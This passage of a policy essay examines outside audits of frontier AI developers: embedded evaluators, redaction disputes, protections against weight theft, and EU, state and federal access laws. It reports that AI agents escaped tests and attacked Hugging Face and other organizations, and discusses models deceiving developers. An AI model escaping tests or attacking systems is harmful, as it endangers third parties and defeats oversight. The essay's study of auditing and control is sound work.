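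Critics have made the same complaint about OpenAI's later arrangements. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors OpenAI chose in November have "very narrow scopes to their access".

METR thought the exercise set "an excellent precedent" for independent investigations of such incidents. OpenAI had given outsiders access while its own investigation was under way, shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, and supplied more data when the investigators found gaps. A wider scope would also have been hard to cover in six days.

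METR wrote in a footnote that it depends on strong working relationships with AI companies. It knew its report might discourage developers from bringing in outsiders after future incidents, and said this had affected its judgment calls in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. It stood by its substantive conclusions.

METR is right that the investigation was a good precedent for cooperation, but the footnote shows why cooperation isn't enough. An auditor that needs a developer's permission for its next investigation has a reason to soften its report even if nobody asks it to. Independent mechanics are in a better position because their customers pay them, and Ford cannot stop them from telling customers that its cars are badly made.

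### The pledges of September 2026

In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a more permanent arrangement in which every leading developer would give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access." The evaluators would verify that the developer followed its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine its training processes as well as its finished models. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its competitors. Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI on September 12, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

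Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) objected that Anthropic can revoke any authority held by METR, which Amodei had named as an example. A bank supervisor, by contrast, answers to the government. Gyges also quoted METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research center that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argued that METR would probably have to withdraw from auditing Anthropic under the standards that apply to accountants.

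The AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition that includes METR, published its conditions in a letter on September 18. It asked for the same access that a company's own risk assessors have, direct access to the company's board, freedom to publish and protection from retaliation, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026). The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell signed the letter. Some of the organizations behind it stood to gain the access they demanded, but protection from retaliation would also address the fear METR had admitted three weeks earlier.

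*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper from the AI governance research organization GovAI, recommended continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Apollo Research warned that embedded evaluations might achieve little if companies ignored the findings when making development decisions.

*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI published its own principles, one of which gives a company time to fix what assessors find before they publish it. Security researchers commonly give software companies this time because attackers could exploit a flaw the company hasn't yet fixed. The case for a delay is weaker when nobody outside the company can exploit the finding, for instance if assessors discover that managers overruled a safety team.

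### The dispute over publication

Anthropic's Amodei had said publicly that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had publicly endorsed "editorial independence". In October, Reuters reported that both companies were seeking much more control in private negotiations, citing two people familiar with the talks. According to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026), both wanted strict control over what evaluators published until at least October 5, and Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had moved on by October 8.

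The companies disputed parts of this account, but their replies confirmed that they kept some control over evaluations. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish, while new ones need its approval for their reports until they have learned how its models work. OpenAI said that it didn't want to approve whole reports, but that it usually removes confidential details and evaluators can disclose that it has made large cuts.

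Anthropic's change of terms shows in METR's reviews of its August 2026 Risk Report, in which the company assesses the dangers of its own models. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under the old terms. They read only Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto their review or redact any part of it, though it did neither.

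Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced a new arrangement on October 15, in which six METR staff members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that they have almost the same access to internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team, and that the company cannot veto publication of their risk analyses. This is close to an equal-access rule, under which independent repairers would get the same tools as Deere's dealers. But Anthropic can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

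METR published two results of its deeper access on November 5. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR could thus publicly contradict Anthropic on an important point.

The other publication, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, with redactions it described as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it said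 some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they hid.

METR and Anthropic researchers were very uncertain about how to interpret much of the hidden evidence. This makes the redactions more harmful, because other experts might have had better explanations. Cotra, one of the Hugging Face investigators, had argued against relying on private judgments like these in a personal essay, *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, so an evaluator can't just check a company against a standard. Cotra argued that people can't develop such standards if they have to rely on opaque judgment.

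### What OpenAI's assessors got

OpenAI announced its four embedded assessors on November 16, and their terms differ. The table compares the published terms for two of these pilots with those for the Hugging Face investigation and METR's work at Anthropic.

| Auditor and developer | Main access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July to August | About 1,300 transcripts, message board records, nine researchers | OpenAI could redact any non-public information |
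| METR at Anthropic, from October | Internal tools and systems, almost as for Anthropic's risk-assessment team | Anthropic can redact non-public information, and METR can disclose that it has |
| Transluce at OpenAI, from December | A handful of models, selected tests, past transcripts, safety documents | OpenAI can request redactions; no results on internal-only models |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, four months | Selected models and training checkpoints, training data, monitoring records, researchers | OpenAI can request redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable |

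Apollo Research's staff also face restrictions on conversations with OpenAI employees. NPR reports that if an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list contacts them, they have to involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. They can publish what they learn in an approved conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently, though they may say that OpenAI declined to confirm something. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list.

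Confirmation by OpenAI protects readers from office gossip, and Apollo Research's right to report a refusal makes it harder for OpenAI to hide something by refusing to confirm it. The approved list is more damaging because an employee who thinks the company is ignoring a danger is unlikely to say so if the company has to know about the conversation. Von Arx also complained that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where employees might discuss such disagreements.

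Goodfire may get the deepest look at OpenAI's models. Its researchers will analyze model internals to monitor and debug training runs, a form of access that auditors lacked at the start of the year. Goodfire will publish some findings, but the main readers of its assessments will be OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training in which a model earns rewards for good results). It can set its own priorities within that run, which gives it a wider brief than the seven questions of the summer.

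Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots because OpenAI held them voluntarily, but concludes that they fall short of Altman's pledge. They may satisfy the weaker White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies agreed to work with independent auditors or evaluators. OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Transluce expects broader access in early 2027 but has not settled the details with OpenAI.

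As of early December 2026, Anthropic has come closer than OpenAI to providing the access that both companies' chief executives promised. Both companies still control the evidence that evaluators publish.

### Trade secrets

Anthropic says it keeps some information private because the information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, like details of computing and training. The commercial concern is hard to dismiss, since evidence about how much AI speeds up a company's research may be what a competitor would want to copy. A person who had dealt with the labs told Reuters that the information they consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk.

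Developers usually have auditors work under supervision in the developer's offices and on its devices. Auditors leave their files there, and the developer checks whatever they want to take out. This lets auditors read far more than a developer would send them, and GovAI counts the combination of deeper access and stronger security as an advantage of embedded assessments. OpenAI lists a secure on-site environment among its protocols, and the Hugging Face investigators worked in much the same way.

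Review before publication also lets the developer see every embarrassing finding before the public does. Under Apollo Research's terms, OpenAI may not request a redaction just because a finding is unfavorable, but a company can almost always give another reason. Evaluators and labs have also discussed having the developer's employees watch auditors work. That would make copying harder, but it would also reveal what the auditors suspect, and the developer's staff may be less candid with auditors when a colleague is in the room.

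Redactions need an outside reviewer who can compare the redacted and unredacted versions. METR did this for a pilot risk report that Anthropic wrote in 2025, and commented publicly on the company's redactions. A second organization could do the same for METR's own reports on Anthropic. Readers would still have to trust someone else's account of the hidden evidence, but they would no longer have to accept the developer's word that a redaction was necessary.

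Time limits on redactions would also help, because many technical secrets lose their value quickly. Transluce's published terms include none, so OpenAI could keep a detail hidden long after its competitors had worked it out.

### Evaluators who move to a rival

According to Reuters, the labs worry that embedded evaluators could take proprietary information to competitors. A supervised room stops evaluators from copying files, but they can still remember what they read. One proposal would bar evaluators embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. OpenAI's protocols also include conflict-of-interest disclosures and "cool off periods".

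Under a typical cooling-off rule, someone who has seen a company's confidential methods agrees to wait a set number of months before taking a job with a competitor. This protects the company if the information goes out of date before the wait ends. AI development moves so fast that six months might be enough to protect many training techniques.

Such rules burden auditors. Few people have the skills to examine a leading model, and a long wait would put some of them off. A ban on working at two labs at once is reasonable for individuals but would do harm if it covered whole organizations. An evaluator that works with several developers, as METR does with Anthropic and OpenAI, can notice when one is unusually careless. California law could also hinder enforcement, because both companies are based there and the state generally voids agreements that stop people from working for a competitor.

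Employees pose the same risk, which also weakens the objection. An engineer who leaves OpenAI for Anthropic takes years of knowledge with them, and OpenAI has to rely mainly on confidentiality agreements and trade secret law. An evaluator who spends six weeks with a few models knows much less. Developers can reasonably ask evaluators to accept the same confidentiality duties as staff, plus a short cooling-off period, but the risk that evaluators will change jobs doesn't justify giving them much less access than a new employee gets.

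### Theft of the weights

A developer can't take back stolen weights, and vetting auditors the way carmakers vet locksmiths doesn't stop a hacker from using a stolen auditor password. But auditors need to run experiments on the weights, which rarely requires having a copy of them.

With a hosted research interface, an auditor writes a program, for example one that trains a probe on a model's activations, and sends it to the developer's servers. The program runs there alongside the model, and the auditor gets back only the results. The developer can also cap how much data leaves the server each day.

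The cap gives strong protection because weights take up so much space. Llama 3.3, the open-weight model in several of the auditing experiments, has about 70 billion weights. At two bytes each, they fill 140 gigabytes. If the interface released at most 100 megabytes a day, a thief who used the whole allowance would need

140,000 megabytes ÷ 100 megabytes per day = 1,400 days

or almost four years. A thief who accepted a slightly worse copy could squeeze each weight into half a byte and finish in 350 days. This limit holds however clever the thief is, as long as all the data leaves through the interface. The largest proprietary models would probably take longer still, and the developer would have months to notice.

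The same daily export cap affects honest auditors. The activations for one 100-token reply from Llama 3.3 take up about 131 megabytes, so an auditor couldn't export even one full set in a day. The auditor could still analyze millions of replies on the server and export only a probe's scores, which are tiny. This works for planned tests but is less convenient for someone who doesn't yet know what to look for and wants to explore the raw activations, so the interface would need good tools for viewing data on the server.

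A hosted interface has other weaknesses. A small leak could still reveal part of a model, such as the single layer that Carlini and colleagues recovered from OpenAI's models. The developer can also see every experiment, and an auditor can't directly confirm that the interface runs the real model instead of a better-behaved substitute.

Secure enclaves can help with the last two problems. An enclave is a protected part of a processor that keeps its memory encrypted, so even the machine's owner can't read it. The processor also computes a fingerprint of whatever someone loads into the enclave and signs the fingerprint with a key built into the chip. If anyone changes the software or the weights, the fingerprint changes.

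In this kind of audit, the developer loads encrypted weights into the enclave and the auditor loads encrypted test questions. Each side checks the fingerprint to make sure the enclave is running the program they agreed on. The enclave then runs the test and releases only the agreed result, perhaps a score. Engineers call this mutual privacy because the auditor never sees the weights and the developer never sees the questions. Hiding the questions also prevents the developer from training a model to pass the test.

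The fingerprint proves only which model took the test. To show that customers use the same model, the developer would also need to provide signed fingerprints from the servers that run its product. Researchers have also broken several enclave designs by tampering with the hardware, and the developer or its cloud supplier physically controls the machines.

Mutual privacy also suits some audits much better than others. Both sides have to approve the program in advance, which is fine for a standard test of dangerous capabilities. The Hugging Face investigators could not have worked that way, because they found out which data they were missing only during the investigation and had to go back for more. An investigation like theirs needs people who can read records and follow up on surprises.

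None of these methods would have changed what METR could publish about Anthropic. An enclave or an interface can protect the weights while an auditor studies them, but in November Anthropic objected to the publication of what METR had learned. The risk of stolen weights is a good reason to refuse auditors a copy, but not to refuse them experiments on the developer's own servers or to censor their conclusions.

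### Users' conversations

Developers have a duty to protect what people tell chatbots about their health, work and families. But privacy is a weak reason for a company to withhold records of its own tests, and many of the records that auditors want contain no users' conversations. The 1,300 transcripts in the Hugging Face investigation came from agents that OpenAI was testing, and the records in the Transluce pilot come from training and evaluation runs.

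Some questions require real conversations. An auditor who wants to know whether a chatbot encourages people in a mental health crisis can't rely entirely on invented ones. The developer could remove names and addresses before sharing the conversations, but one about a rare illness in a small town may still identify someone.

Statistics are safer. Suppose an auditor asks how many users sought help with fraud last month. The developer can count them on its own servers and add a random number to the total before releasing it, so that the answer reveals very little about whether any one person is included. This technique is called differential privacy. In a common version, where each user adds at most one to the count, the average size of the random number is

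1 ÷ ε

where ε (epsilon) sets how much the answer may reveal about any one user. If ε is 0.1, the random number averages 10 in size. A true count of 3,000 might come out as 2,991, which is still useful. A true count of 3 might come out as 14 or −6, which tells the auditor almost nothing.

Differential privacy works well for common problems and badly for rare ones, and the rare ones may be the most serious. To study these, someone has to read the conversations. Developers' staff already do this when they investigate abuse. A few auditors could work under the same rules in a supervised room, with software to find the relevant conversations and hide personal details the auditors don't need. The main danger is that the software misses cases, so auditors would also need a random sample of the conversations it rejected. Users should know that outsiders may read what they write, and some will object,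 as some drivers did when they learned where their cars were sending data.

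## Laws and lawsuits that can compel access to AI models

OpenAI and Anthropic give auditors access voluntarily, so either company could stop. Some laws compel access, but mostly for government officials, people suing a developer, and auditors the developer has to hire. Independent researchers have almost no legal right to examine a model.

### What the European Commission can demand

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, can ask their developers for documents and other information. If this information doesn't show whether a developer is complying with the act, the office can evaluate the model itself. It can also evaluate the most capable models to investigate "systemic risks", or large-scale dangers to the public, especially after a panel of independent scientists has raised an alert.

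To evaluate a model, the Commission can request access through an application programming interface (a connection that lets outside software query the model) or through other technical means, "including source code". The request must give reasons and set a deadline. This provision doesn't mention weights or activations. "Other technical means" probably covers them, but a developer could argue that the interface and the code are sufficient. Source code alone would reveal little, because a model's behavior depends mainly on its weights.

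A developer that refuses access or gives misleading information can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. The Commission can also restrict a model's sale in the EU or have it withdrawn.

The Commission may appoint independent experts to evaluate a model. This gives some outsiders access, but they work on the Commission's questions and must protect the developer's trade secrets.

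### Does the act cover a test that went wrong?

The Commission has had these powers since August 2, 2026. In October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about AI agents that had escaped from tests over the summer. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described this as the first test of the rules. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic's Claude had attacked three organizations. The Commission wanted more detail on the breaches, including whether they had affected anyone based in the EU.

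The European Commission could open formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic in December or delay them until January, according to a Bloomberg report described in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission has said only that it is assessing the companies' replies.

Lawyers dispute whether the act covers these incidents, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). Both happened during testing, and the act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. The exemption doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", and Hugging Face's servers were part of the real world. But the act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, and an escape hardly fits that definition.

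Bloomberg's sources offered a different argument, that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The act gives this some support, because it requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce the risks that stem from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use. The companies can answer that this duty begins only once a model is on the market. If they are right, the Commission's access would begin with the finished product, about where outside evaluators used to start, and models used only internally could stay out of its reach.

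### Outside evaluators under the code of practice

The EU's code of practice protects evaluators from retaliation. Companies that sign its safety chapter also agree to have qualified outside evaluators test a model for systemic risks before release. They can skip this if the model is similar to or safer than one already found acceptable, or if they search for qualified evaluators and can't find any.

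Signatories also agree that, after release, they will give some outside evaluators free access to the model, its chains of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards. That version lets evaluators see what a user could do after defeating the safeguards. Researchers can apply for this access, but the company writes the selection criteria and decides who meets them.

The code is voluntary. Companies can show compliance with the act by signing and following the code, but those that decline to sign, as Meta did in 2025, must show compliance another way. The code gives evaluators no right to appeal if a signatory turns them away, though the Commission could consider the refusal when judging whether the company has assessed its risks properly.

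### State laws and the missing audit

American states have mostly required developers to publish and report information rather than open their models.

| Measure | Status | Outside audit | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | None | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | None | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
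| Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | In force from January 2027, audits from January 2028 | Yearly, on compliance | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | Bill in committee | Yearly, on compliance; for the largest developers, also on whether their safeguards are adequate | $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million for violating an emergency order that suspends or restricts a model |

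SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. It doesn't require an audit, although California's AI policy working group had recommended third-party audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that New York's law requires the same frameworks and transparency reports as California's. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) described the law the governor signed that December as also requiring a yearly independent audit. Accounts differ on when the audit clause was dropped, but the amended law does not include it, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Governor Hochul,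 who had also obtained changes to the state's repair bill, negotiated the amendment with lawmakers and signed it on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

The New York State Senate's amended text of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lets the attorney general seek penalties from a large developer that breaks its own framework. Without an auditor, the attorney general may have to rely on the developer's own reports or on a whistleblower to learn of a violation. The act creates no private right to sue. Every three months, large developers must send a state office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from models they use internally, but the public can't obtain these summaries through a records request.

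Both states require developers to report "critical safety incidents", within 72 hours in New York and normally within 15 days in California. Their definitions are narrow:

- Theft of a model's weights counts if it results in death or bodily injury.
- Loss of control of a model counts on the same condition.
- A model's deception of its developer counts if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and didn't occur in a test designed to elicit it.
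- Other harm counts if it results from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

A thief could therefore copy a leading model's weights without the developer having to report it under the theft provision. Goyal and colleagues point out that the attack on Hugging Face didn't trigger mandatory reporting either. A law that gave investigators access to a developer's logs after a "critical safety incident", defined this way, would not have given them access in that case.

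Illinois became the first state to require yearly independent audits when its governor signed an AI safety law in early July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Only the state's attorney general can enforce it (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*).

An engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates final passage, shows what its drafters meant by access. The auditor gets "all materials reasonably necessary" to check compliance, including unredacted copies of what the developer has published. The developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict copying and note-taking. The text doesn't mention running the model or interviewing staff. Such an audit could reveal that a developer skipped a test it had promised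 to run, but probably not that the model had deceived its testers. The developer may also redact the report before state officials see it.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in Congress on July 23, 2026, with four colleagues from both parties. The bill was referred to two committees that day, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no later action. If the bill passed, it would give some outside auditors much stronger rights than any state law does.

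The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require large AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they were following their own safety frameworks. A developer counts as "large" if it has had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress’s Best* explains that the audit would not closely evaluate the framework itself, so a developer could pass by keeping weak promises.

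"Very large" developers, those with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over the same period, would also need an independent verification organization (IVO). The Commerce Department would license IVOs to judge whether a developer's safeguards were adequate, including for models the developer used only internally.

An IVO could demand timely access to unredacted materials, records, staff, systems and any other information reasonably necessary for its work. The developer could impose security rules, but only ones narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. The IVO would have to describe any material limit on its access in its report. A developer that refused access could face penalties of up to $1 million a day, a thousand times the maximum under Oregon's repair law.

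The phrase "reasonably necessary" is the weak point of the FRONTIER Act's access provision. The EPA avoided arguments about how secret a carmaker's document was by asking whether dealers already had it. The Act has no similar test, so an IVO that wanted activations might have to prove it needed them. "Systems" presumably includes models, but the provision doesn't specify whether the IVO could read their internals or train them further.

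The bill handles publication better. An IVO would report at least every six months, sending its findings to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not edit the government's copy first. The developer would publish a redacted version within 30 days. Federal or participating state officials who thought a redaction was too broad could ask a new under secretary of commerce for AI security to review it against the original. METR's readers have no such check on Anthropic's redactions. Under the bill, however, members of the public could not request a review, and the bill doesn't specify how quickly a developer must restore text it should not have removed.

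The bill also defines a critical safety incident more broadly than the state laws do. It includes any theft of weights and any loss of control, whether or not someone is hurt. The Hugging Face attack would probably have qualified, although the bill doesn't define "loss of control". The developer would have 72 hours to report such an incident. The under secretary could then order an additional assessment, which OpenAI could not have limited to seven agreed questions.

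Developers would still choose their IVO, and they might prefer a lenient one. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement to prevent this, and a body to audit the auditors, modeled on the one that oversees US accounting firms. The bill's licensing system would provide some of this oversight. An IVO could lose its license if a model it had verified turned out to lack adequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient fix.

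However, "adequate" would be hard to define. Under the bill, safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A developer that expects its model to cure diseases could use this test to justify serious risk, and an IVO would have no settled method for checking the calculation.

The licensing agency also needs independence. In November 2026, PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* reported that officials at the Commerce Department's existing AI center had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The FRONTIER Act would require GAO to report each year on how independent IVOs are from the AI industry, but a politically favored developer might benefit more from pressure on the officials who license IVOs than from influence over the IVOs themselves.

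The bill would also restrict state laws. According to the sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), its preemption clause is aimed at laws like those of California, New York and Illinois. Congress could replace Illinois's audit requirement before the first audit took place. Auditors would still be better off overall if the bill passed with its access provisions intact. But those provisions could be removed, just as a House committee removed the telematics provisions from the REPAIR Act in May.

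### What a lawsuit can extract

Someone who sues an AI developer in a US court can demand evidence through discovery, the stage in which each side must give the other relevant material. The request must be relevant to a claim or defense and proportionate to the case. If the developer objects, a judge decides. If the developer disobeys the judge's order, the judge can fine it, treat disputed facts as proved, or rule for the other side.

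The New York Times has obtained ChatGPT logs this way. It sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles to train models, and other news publishers brought similar cases. The publishers wanted the logs to see how often ChatGPT reproduced their work. They first asked for 120 million conversations, and the parties agreed on a sample of 20 million from the tens of billions that OpenAI had kept.

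OpenAI later proposed to search the sample and hand over only the conversations that appeared relevant. It argued that more than 99.99 percent of the sample had nothing to do with the case and that producing all of it would invade users' privacy. In November 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample with identifying details removed. Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026.

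The judges reasoned that even conversations containing no news articles could matter to OpenAI's fair use defense. The publishers could not measure how common copying was if they had only suspected copies. Auditors need unfiltered samples for the same reason.

To protect privacy, the judges relied on the small size of the sample relative to the total, the removal of identifying details, and a protective order, which limits who can see evidence and how they can use it. These safeguards reduce the risk considerably, but the users had little say. Wang rejected attempts by some users to intervene against an earlier order that made OpenAI preserve deleted chats.

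Courts have similar arrangements for code and training data. Under a typical protective order, the other side's lawyers and approved experts inspect source code on a computer with no internet connection and can print only limited excerpts. In one group of lawsuits brought by authors against OpenAI, the parties agreed that training data would be inspected in a secure room at the company's offices, with no recording devices allowed. If a judge decided a case required it, an expert could use the same method to run experiments on a model's weights without taking a copy.

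A developer's control of the equipment can still disrupt an inspection. In 2024, OpenAI gave the Times and the Daily News two virtual machines (computers simulated in software) to search its training data. The publishers' lawyers and experts had spent more than 150 hours searching when OpenAI's engineers accidentally erased the results on one of the machines. The lawyers said they had no reason to think the erasure was deliberate. An auditor who works on a developer's computers should therefore have a right to backups.

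The 20 million conversations far outnumber the roughly 1,300 transcripts that METR's investigators received, although the publishers got none of the agents' internal test records. But litigation is a poor substitute for an audit. A plaintiff needs a legal injury, which someone worried about a future danger usually lacks. Discovery is also slow. The publishers had been in court for about two years when Stein upheld the order. The protective order also generally bars them from using the logs outside the case, so if their experts noticed that ChatGPT was encouraging people to harm themselves, they could not simply publish a paper about it.

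### Independent researchers

In *AI Auditing*, Farley and Lansang (2025) argue for government-mandated audits, partly because legal barriers and technical interference hamper people who audit without a mandate. Their proposal would help professional auditors more than university researchers pursuing their own questions.

The EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers the closest existing equivalent to a right of access to AI models. It lets them request internal data from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to study systemic risks, such as the spread of illegal content or threats to elections. Researchers apply to a national regulator, often Ireland's, because many platforms have their European headquarters there.

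The regulator checks that applicants belong to a research organization, are independent of commercial interests, have disclosed their funding and can keep the data secure. Applicants must also promise to publish their results free of charge. The regulator has 80 working days to decide. If it approves the application, it orders the platform to provide the data, which researchers may have to analyze in a secure computing environment.

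The platform has 15 days to ask for changes. It can object only that it doesn't have the data, or that access would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets, and it has to propose an alternative. The regulator then decides. The Commission can fine a platform up to 6 percent of its worldwide turnover for breaking the act. Companies that host embedded evaluators approve the people, the questions or both, but a platform under this act controls neither.

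The act has had modest results so far. It began to bind the largest platforms in 2023, but researchers could not use its procedure for obtaining internal data until the Commission's detailed rules took effect on October 29, 2025. As with Maine's telematics law, the legal right was of little use until there was a working way to exercise it.

The Commission issued the first penalty over a simpler right, which covers data that is already public on a platform. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to this data. Two months earlier it had preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok made their procedures for requesting public data too burdensome. These cases show that the Commission will act on researchers' complaints, but not how well the procedure works for internal data, which platforms have more reason to withhold.

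The act might apply to some AI products. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search feature had about 120 million monthly users in the EU in 2025, well over the threshold for a very large search engine. Researchers could use the procedure to request records of what such a service told people about an election. But the right covers a service's data, and a regulator might not interpret that to include new experiments on the model. A researcher who wanted to train a probe on the model's activations would still need the developer's permission.

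## A repair order rewritten for an AI developer

No law gives independent researchers the kind of access to AI models that Deere's settlement gives independent repairers to tractors. Rewriting the settlement's main clauses for an AI developer can show which of them still work, and so how far the precedent reaches. People have already proposed repair rights for AI, but the best-known proposal would grant something other than what auditors want.

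### Chowdhury's proposal

In the TED talk *Your right to repair AI systems*, Chowdhury (2024) describes how farmers fought to repair their own AI-powered tractors. Chowdhury proposes that everyone should be able to report problems with AI systems, patch them or retrain them for their own purposes. Chowdhury sees the repair movement in consumer electronics as a promising model, and argues that AI will not reach its full potential unless non-experts help develop it.

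Suppose a clinic's chatbot keeps misunderstanding patients who speak a local dialect. Today the clinic can complain and wait. Under Chowdhury's proposal it could also fix the problem itself, or pay someone else to.

The access the clinic needs depends on what it wants to do. To report the fault, it needs only a recipient who is required to read the report. It can often patch the chatbot by changing the instructions and filters around the model. To retrain the model, it needs either the weights or a training service run by the developer. Anyone with enough computing power can already retrain an open-weight model, so a legal right of access would matter most for proprietary ones.

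In the panel discussion *The Symbiotic Right to Repair an Algorithm*, Schlosser, Raskin and colleagues used "repair" more loosely and asked how people might repair their relationships of trust with algorithms.

Auditors mostly want to examine models, while Chowdhury wants people to change them. Nobody in the repair fights had to separate the two, because a mechanic reads a code to fix the fault. The difference matters for AI because changing a model is much riskier than examining it.

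### Doubts about repairing software

*AI Maintenance* (2023) compares maintaining a model to maintaining a car. The repairs it describes range from a quick patch, through replacing a module or upgrading part of the model, to rebuilding the whole model. If the clinic's chatbot recommended a dangerous dose of a painkiller, a filter that blocked answers about doses would be a patch that left the error in the model. Retraining might correct the error but could also change the answers to unrelated questions.

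*Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) mentions a case in which making a model unlearn something to reduce its bias lowered its accuracy too much. It can also be hard to tell whether a repair to a model has worked, whereas a mechanic who replaces a spark plug can drive the car and see whether the misfire code comes back. According to *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023), some formal definitions of an AI "patch" have failed to guarantee that the vulnerability is gone.

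In *Considering a Right to Repair Software*, Gomulkiewicz (2022) raised similar doubts about ordinary programs. Fixing one bug has a substantial chance of creating another, and years of fixes leave a large program less and less orderly. Customers can't reach software that runs in the cloud. Repairing a program usually requires its source code, which many companies guard as their most valuable trade secret. Someone also has to be liable if a repair causes damage, and programmers who contribute to open-source software refuse that liability. Gomulkiewicz suggests that narrower rights would serve customers better: to go back to an earlier version, to refuse an update, and to receive repairs for a set period.

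Most of this concerns changing software, so it is a weak objection to auditors. Reading a model's activations introduces no bugs, and retraining a separate copy on the developer's servers doesn't change the version customers use. The right to go back to an earlier version would even help auditors. METR's investigators, for example, could not question the main model behind the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI had deactivated it.

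Changing Lanes (2025), a newsletter, raises a different objection about self-driving software. An owner who botches an ordinary repair mostly bears the risk, but a badly calibrated camera can make a car steer wrongly at full speed and kill someone else. The error may also appear only in rare conditions, weeks after the repair. The newsletter therefore argues against any right for owners to repair such systems themselves. It also argues against letting manufacturers control all repairs, and proposes certified repairers, a standard diagnostic port, and self-tests after every critical repair. Aviation works roughly this way. Independent companies still make aircraft parts under strict approval, even though substandard third-party bolts failed on a Partnair flight in 1989 and the crash killed everyone on board.

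If everyone had a right to retrain the most capable proprietary models, somebody would use it to remove their safeguards. That danger to other people is a good reason to reject such a right, but not to reject Chowdhury's right to report problems. It also has little bearing on whether to give access to vetted auditors who examine a model without releasing a changed one.

### Listed functions

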